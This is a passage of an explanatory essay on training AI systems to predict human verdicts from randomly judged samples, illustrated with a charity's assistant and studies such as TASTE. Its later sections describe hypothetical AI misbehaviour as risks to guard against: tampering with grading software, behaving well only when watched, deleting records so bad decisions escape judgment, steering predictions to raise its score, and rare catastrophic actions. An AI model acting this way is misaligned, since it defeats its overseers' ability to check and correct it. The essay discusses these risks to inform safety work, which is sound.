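The charity could ignore the predictions and report 70%. A method called prediction-powered inference does better by using the verdicts to correct the predictions:

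corrected average = 0.80 + (0.70 − 0.78) = 0.72

The assistant was too optimistic by 0.08 on the judged decisions, so the charity subtracts 0.08 from the overall figure. The result is higher than 70% because the decisions drawn happened to look slightly worse to the assistant than the average decision.

The corrected average is also more precise than the average of the verdicts alone if the predictions are accurate enough. With 100 verdicts and a 70% approval rate, the usual 95% interval runs from about 61% to 79%. If the gaps between verdict and prediction have a standard deviation of 0.35, the interval for the corrected average runs from about 65% to 79%. Subtracting poor predictions, though, can add noise. *PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) multiplies every prediction by a number λ between 0 and 1, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. In our example, the estimate is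 0.72 with λ = 1, 0.71 with λ = 0.5, and 0.70, the trustees' approval rate, with λ = 0.

An assistant can be too optimistic about the replies it chooses even if its predictions for individual replies are right on average. Suppose five possible replies each have a 70% chance of approval, and each prediction is independently equally likely to be 8 percentage points too high or too low. The assistant picks the reply with the highest prediction, so the prediction for its chosen reply will be 78% in 31 cases out of 32. Judging a random sample of the decisions it actually made will reveal this bias, but testing its predictions on randomly chosen replies won't.

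Divekar and Majumder used the method for an Amazon shopping application in India, where customers often mix Hindi and English in their searches. A language model rewrote the searches in plain English, and the engineers had only a few days to check whether this improved the results. People judged the results of 100 searches, and an AI judged about 8,400 more. The combined estimate identified the better of two sets of rewriting instructions, and a trial with real customers confirmed the choice.

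On a public set of shopping searches where the right answer was known, estimates based only on AI judgments were significantly biased. Thirty human-judged searches alone gave a standard error of 4.45 percentage points. Adding AI judgments of 3,000 more searches reduced this to 3.67, about as much as 14 more human-judged searches would have. Using 60,000 AI judgments instead of 3,000 brought no further improvement, because the number of human judgments limits how well anyone can measure the AI's errors.

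The corrected average also doesn't show which decisions the trustees would disapprove of. There are about 2,800 of these among the 10,000, and a low prediction is only a hint that a decision is one of them. Splitting the verdicts by type of decision gives a rough idea of where the problems are. With five types and 20 verdicts on each, for example, the correction for each type is uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way.

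The charity can use the verdicts both to measure the assistant and to train it, as long as it records each prediction before the draw. Each verdict then tests the assistant before training it. The 72% describes the assistant as it was during the year, and the next year's verdicts will show whether the training helped.

### How well do current models predict experts' verdicts?

The most direct evidence comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a study that resembles the test Christiano proposed. It examined whether AI models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four researchers scored each group of proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, then revised their scores.

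Before the discussions, researchers' preferences agreed with those of the other pair an estimated 53% of the time. Afterwards, counting only strong preferences, agreement rose to 68%. Some of the disagreements had been about whether a technique would work, but others arose because somebody had misread the proposal. A model trained on the first scores would therefore have learned partly from misreadings.

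For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only strongly felt preferences where the scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs of proposals. They estimate that researchers agree on these pairs 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time. Two other leading models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did about as well as chance.

Even the 60% may be partly luck. If twenty people answered 92 such questions by tossing coins, the best of them would typically get about 60% right. The evidence of ability is firmer for the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different research questions, where Fable 5 scored 69%. If those 74 are part of the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it.

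With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so differences of a few points between models mean little. But a model that could predict these researchers as well as they agree with each other would very probably have scored clearly above chance, and almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap.

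The human figure of 77% is how often the researchers' own opinions matched. They weren't trying to predict their colleagues' opinions, and people who were might have done better. One reader of *TASTE* also objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The study may therefore be weak evidence of how well models would predict the conclusions of someone who had studied a proposal for a week.

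If a model is right 60% of the time on evenly balanced questions, its predictions add almost nothing to a sample of verdicts. Even with ideal confidence levels, combining them with 100 verdicts would be about as good as having 104 verdicts. If the model were right 77% of the time, it would be like having 141. If an assistant predicted a charity's trustees as poorly as these models predict researchers, the charity would have little reason to use the predictions in place of verdicts.

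Predicting researchers' judgments is also a different skill from judging research. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts on their taste in experimental research. For questions that an experiment can settle, developers would do better to train on the result, because training on experts' verdicts could teach a model to copy their mistakes.

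## Where does the comparison with AI training break down?

In theory, a training signal and a payout lead to the same prediction, but they act at different times. A trader considers what she could win or lose on a question before she answers it. A trained model's answer comes from parameters that developers adjusted after earlier verdicts. Those adjustments made the model accurate on the questions people judged, but it may generalise from them in ways nobody wanted.

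### Past scores instead of expected pay

Suppose every letter the charity's trustees have approved so far was both polite and fair, and every letter they rejected was neither. One model could have learned to look for politeness and another for fairness, and both would have earned the same scores. Their predictions differ only when the assistant drafts a polite letter that cheats a supplier. The politeness model predicts approval, whereas a trader who had relied on politeness could still realise that the trustee would object and change her forecast, because a mistake would cost her money.

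Random judging corrects such mistakes if they are common. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano notes that models can fail after release because the world changes or because some patterns in the training data were coincidences. Continually labelling a random sample of real decisions helps with both problems, because new kinds of decision appear among the labels as often as they do in the work. This argument largely removed Christiano's earlier doubt that training by human judges could help define correct behaviour for advanced AI.

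The correction can be slow, though. If polite but unfair letters make up 1% of the charity's decisions, there is a 37% chance that none of the year's 100 verdicts falls on one. Christiano calculates in *Handling adversarial errors* that if people judge 1% of decisions, a model that needs ten corrections will make about 1,000 bad decisions before it has received them. At a judging rate of 0.01%, it will make 100,000. He considers this the biggest reason to give each decision a significant chance of being checked. Dai warns in *Counterfactual Oracles* that a model may perform very badly while it is adjusting to a change.

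Traders can also stay out of markets they don't understand. Someone who can't read Portuguese will leave a market on a Portuguese contract alone, and readers can tell from the low trading volume not to rely on the price. A model returns a number for every input. Developers can have it pass a decision to a trustee when its confidence is low, but that confidence is also learned from past scores, and the politeness model would have high confidence in its score for the unfair letter. Comparing separately trained models works better in this case, because the politeness model and the fairness model would give the letter different scores, but it won't help if all the models have learned to look for politeness.

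Organisers can also more easily know what a trader wants, which is usually money. In the replies to *Counterfactual Oracles*, readers compare two models. One keeps its predictions close to the verdicts. The other keeps down the error that the grading software records, and would tamper with the software if it got the chance. Until then, the two behave identically, so developers can't use ordinary verdicts to distinguish them. Dai concludes that developers would need some other way, such as examining how the models work inside. Some traders would tamper with a market's settlement too, but organisers know this and can plan for it.

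### Rare disasters

A random sample can give a good estimate of an average but still miss rare events. Suppose one decision in 10,000 is harmful and people judge a random 1%. Among 100,000 decisions, about ten will be harmful, and the chance that people judge at least one of them is about 10%. The 1,000 verdicts would still give an excellent estimate of the overall approval rate.

| Judging rate | Chance of judging at least one of the ten | Harmful decisions up to and including the first one judged, on average |
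| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 65% | 10 |
| 1% | 10% | 100 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 10,000 |

The last column doesn't depend on how rare the harmful decisions are. If they are rarer, it takes longer to reach the first verdict on one. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the organisers would need about 30,000 verdicts. At a judging rate of 1%, the model would make about 300 harmful decisions in that time.

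A market has a partial defence against this. If the price implies a 99% chance of approval and a trader has spotted the danger, she can buy 1,000 No shares for about $10. If 1% of cases are judged and trades on the rest are refunded, she makes $9.90 on average. A model working alone has no such critic, although developers could train a second model to look for faults.

Better verdicts don't solve the problem either. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler, an AI safety researcher, tells the podcast host Daniel Filan that even with a perfect training signal, a system can do everything right in training and then fail. He expects that a really intelligent system with almost any influence on the world could cause an irrecoverable catastrophe in a small number of actions. In another interview with Filan, Christiano imagines a system that works well except that,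 once in a quadrillion decisions, it decides to start killing people, which would barely lower its average score.

### When occasional checking is enough

In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. Rare disasters aren't a concern in such situations, where all that matters is the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain.

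He also gives a more formal version. Suppose a model makes T decisions, no single decision can cost more than ρ, and k decisions go by before a verdict can influence the model. The aim is for its total shortfall, compared with a model that is trying to do what people want, to be at most about

ρ × k × √T

up to a constant factor. The most the model could lose is ρ × T, so the shortfall is k/√T as a share of that, and it shrinks the longer the model runs.

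A forum could meet this condition. If its software rules on 100 million comments, a wrong ruling costs at most ten cents, and k is 100, the formula gives a shortfall of $100,000, or 1% of the $10 million at stake. This assumes that every ruling provides a training signal. If only a random 1% of rulings received verdicts, the signal would be noisier and the shortfall about ten times as large. If a single decision could cost $10 million, the formula would give $10 trillion, which is too large to be a useful guarantee.

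Mathematicians have proved bounds like this for convex problems, where training can't get stuck at a solution worse than the best one. Training a neural network isn't a convex problem, and Christiano offers only an informal argument for that case. He reasons that failing to find the best parameters should hold back a badly behaved model about as much as a well-behaved one. He said the experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with this, and that he would change his mind if new evidence went against it.

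The charity can make many of its decisions low-stakes, and most of its letters already are. Payments are high-stakes if the assistant can empty the bank account, but the trustees could limit the payments it makes alone to $200 each, cap the daily total, and approve anything larger themselves. If 1% of the year's 10,000 decisions need approval and each takes two hours, the trustees would spend another 200 hours.

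Small decisions can add up to something bad. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. AI could still cause huge trouble there if people can't understand what each piece is for. The charity's assistant might sign a hundred small contracts that a trustee would approve individually but that together leave the charity dependent on one supplier. Judging decisions one at a time wouldn't reveal this. The trustees could occasionally deliberate on a whole quarter's decisions as one question.

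For considered judgments, it seems too early to conclude, as one reader of *Low stakes alignment* later did, that existing techniques have solved the low-stakes problem. The best model in Baig and colleagues' study chose the proposal that researchers preferred only 60% of the time.

### Looking for the disasters

When a single decision can be catastrophic, Christiano's most basic suggestion is to search for cases where the model would do harm. People or other AI systems invent situations that might provoke a harmful action. The model proposes an action but has no means of carrying it out. Judges decide whether the action would have been catastrophic, and developers train the model on their verdicts.

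*Online Learning 2* describes a similar idea from Jessica Taylor, another AI safety researcher. Before developers put the system to work, it goes through an exploration phase in which it may choose catastrophic options, because they are only simulated or shown to overseers. Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) suggests that training methods for such problems could be an important part of making AI safe.

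A successful search greatly reduces the number of verdicts needed to find a harmful proposal. If one in 10,000 ordinary cases leads to a harmful proposal, the organisers need about 30,000 random verdicts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, but only about 30 verdicts if the search finds cases where the rate is one in ten. They still need some random verdicts to measure how often harm occurs in ordinary work, because the searchers' cases aren't representative of it.

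The search may also fail to find cases that exist. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) gave human searchers a software tool. Its test task was to produce text in which nobody gets injured, a stand-in for tasks where one failure could be a catastrophe. Christiano would also let searchers alter the model's internal workings directly. They might then show that a certain internal state leads to a harmful action, even if they can't find an input that produces that state.

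But such results are harder to judge. Almost any action is right in some circumstances, and if the searchers have changed the model's internal state, nobody knows what circumstances that state represents. A trustee can't tell whether paying $5,000 to a stranger was wrong without knowing what the stranger had done for the charity. Tools for interpreting the model's internal states would help. Christiano also hopes for formal verification, which would prove that no alteration within set limits leads to a catastrophe.

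### Can the model tell which cases count?

The proof that traders will be honest assumes they can't tell in advance which questions will be judged, and training needs the same condition. The average push on a prediction r towards p is q(p − r), where q is the judging rate. If the model can recognise cases that people will never judge, q is zero for those cases, and no verdict pushes its predictions towards p.

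Suppose the charity's computer adds a line to a decision's file when the decision may be selected for judgment. The line appears in every judged case and in 1% of the others. At a judging rate of 1%, the other 98% of decisions don't carry the line, and how the model treated them would not affect its score. If the line appeared in only half of the judged cases, the damage would be much smaller. The other half would look just like the unmarked cases that are never judged, so the model would learn about unmarked cases at roughly half the usual rate.

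A model may also suspect that it is being tested, but this doesn't help it tell judged cases from unjudged ones if it is equally suspicious in both. The danger comes from test cases that developers write specially, because these may look different from real work. In his interview with Filan, Christiano describes an AI that checks whether anyone is watching and behaves well if so. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports signs that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI system are weakening.

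The best remedy is to take the judged cases from the model's real work and choose them after it has acted. Simulations and test cases that people invent while searching for disasters lack this protection, so good behaviour in them is weaker evidence.

Choosing which decisions to judge after they have been made also assumes that the assistant can't prevent a decision from being judged. An assistant with access to the charity's records could delete the file of a bad decision before the draw, and its developers would never get a verdict on decisions of that kind. In *Human in the counterfactual loop*, Christiano concedes that all forms of oversight have this weakness, because a flexible autonomous system would have many opportunities to cut people out. Developers must either make that impossible or, as he thinks more likely, make sure the system has no motive to do it. The charity can at least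 store its records where the assistant can't change them.

### Predictions that change the outcome

Human traders sometimes lobby judges, but a prediction can influence events just because people read it. Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster normally can't change p(1 − p), the expected loss from uncertainty. But if her report r affects p, she can reduce this loss by making the outcome more certain, and she may misreport slightly to do so.

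Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly on the basis of the prediction. If the AI announces probability r, the chance of a run becomes

r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9)

Here is what several announcements would earn under the quadratic rule.

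| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance after the announcement | Expected pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 8% | 0.92 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.91 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.76 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.91 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.95 |

Three of these announcements (10%, 60% and 90%) are accurate once people have read them. But the AI would score best by announcing that a run is certain, which exaggerates the danger and makes a run very likely.

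Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has this weakness in some situations, and that under fairly mild assumptions the best-scoring prediction is almost never exactly accurate. Chan had also found that proper rules can reward manipulation, and proposed a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model with audits (*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, 2022).

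For yes/no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a suitable rule can make the error as small as the organisers like, provided they know a limit on how strongly the prediction affects the outcome. But the rewards for accuracy then become very uneven. A forecaster might earn millions of dollars near a probability of two thirds and a few cents near one half. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small in every case. The charity could therefore use such a rule if its trustees approve or reject each reply, but not if they rate replies on a scale.

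How developers train the model matters more than which rule they choose. Suppose the newspaper's developers publish a prediction, see how often runs follow, use that frequency as the next prediction, and repeat. The predictions will settle at an accurate figure, because each update treats the outcome as given and doesn't reward the AI for influencing it. The training rule for the charity's assistant works the same way. Oesterheld and colleagues also find that a market of many small traders ends up close to an accurate prediction, since no trader gains much by steering the outcome.

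Accurate predictions can still lead to a bad outcome. In the bank example, predictions that start below 60% settle at 10%, and those that start above 60% settle at 90%. An unlucky first guess above 60% could therefore lead to increasingly accurate forecasts and a very likely bank run.

Choosing between models by their scores brings back the incentive to steer. If the charity keeps whichever model has scored best, it may keep one whose predictions influence the trustees. A reply to *Counterfactual Oracles* describes an extreme case in which developers scramble a model's parameters whenever it fails and leave them alone when it succeeds. Eventually, they will probably have a model that acts to make its future tasks succeed, because any other kind would have been scrambled. The competition between models that Buterin and Mehta recommend is much milder, but it also selects for high scores regardless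 of how the models got them.

### Forecasts for each possible response

Sometimes no single prediction can be accurate, because the prediction changes the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a forecaster who states the chance of many Covid-19 cases. If she puts it above one half, the government imposes social distancing and there are few cases. Otherwise, the government does nothing and there are many.

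She can avoid this by giving two forecasts, one that many cases are certain without distancing and another that they are impossible with it. Both remain correct whatever the government does. This works if her forecast affects the number of cases only through the government's choice. The charity's assistant already makes such predictions, estimating a separate chance of approval for each possible reply.

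Ordinary scoring rules can still reward wrong conditional forecasts, as they do in decision markets, because a forecaster may steer the choice towards whichever option will give her the best score. Boeken and colleagues suggest scoring an unbiased estimate of the gap between the forecast and the real probability. This is difficult for a bank run, which either happens or doesn't, but much easier for a deliberation, because the organisers can hold it twice. If two trustees judge the same reply independently, with verdicts v₁ and v₂, the average of

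(r − v₁)(r − v₂)

is (r − p)². The model then gains nothing by making the trustees' verdicts more predictable, since the loss from uncertainty has disappeared from its score. The charity would need two verdicts for each judged decision, so it could judge only half as many for the same money.

### Training only on unread predictions

The charity can also prevent the influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, consider an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Occasionally, at random, nobody sees its answer, and an automated system later scores the answer against the outcome. The rest of the time, people read the answer, but the oracle gets no reward. It therefore does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer, and it has nothing to gain by manipulating readers.

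They tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If nobody saw the prediction, the companies earned between 0 and 25. If investors saw it, a company earned 70% of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60% of the predicted figure. So if a company would have earned 6 and the network predicted 6, it earned 7.8. The network learned only from predictions that nobody saw, and its error on those fell to zero, but the predictions that investors saw remained too low.

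For company profits this is a serious drawback, because investors want to know what will happen. It matters much less for considered judgments, since the charity wants to know what its trustees would conclude without the AI's influence. For warnings it can be an advantage. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. If an AI forecasts many Covid-19 cases on the assumption that no one reads the forecast, the government learns what will happen if it does nothing, which is what it needs to know. The paper also describes a version in which the forecast goes unread only in the model of the world that the AI uses for planning.

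The organisers still have to carry out the process they want the AI to predict. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment when nobody reads the answer. The organisers also can't hide one oracle's answer and then put the same question to a second, because the first would then do best by predicting a world in which people have read the second's answer.

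Hiding the predicted approval from the charity's trustee may not be enough. The assistant sends the reply with the highest prediction, so if she sees which reply it sent, she knows which one it expected her to prefer. She could judge all three possible replies without knowing which one was sent. This would take more of her time, though she would need to read the contract only once.

It is harder to protect the trustees from the assistant's influence on everything else. After a year of quarterly payments, they may come to see them as normal and judge accordingly, even if they have never seen a prediction. Christiano raises a larger version of this worry with Filan. If people ended up with different views of what is good in a world with AI than in one without it, he wouldn't know which views to trust. The charity could check for a small part of the effect by having people who have never worked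 with the assistant judge some of the same decisions, then comparing their verdicts with the trustees'.
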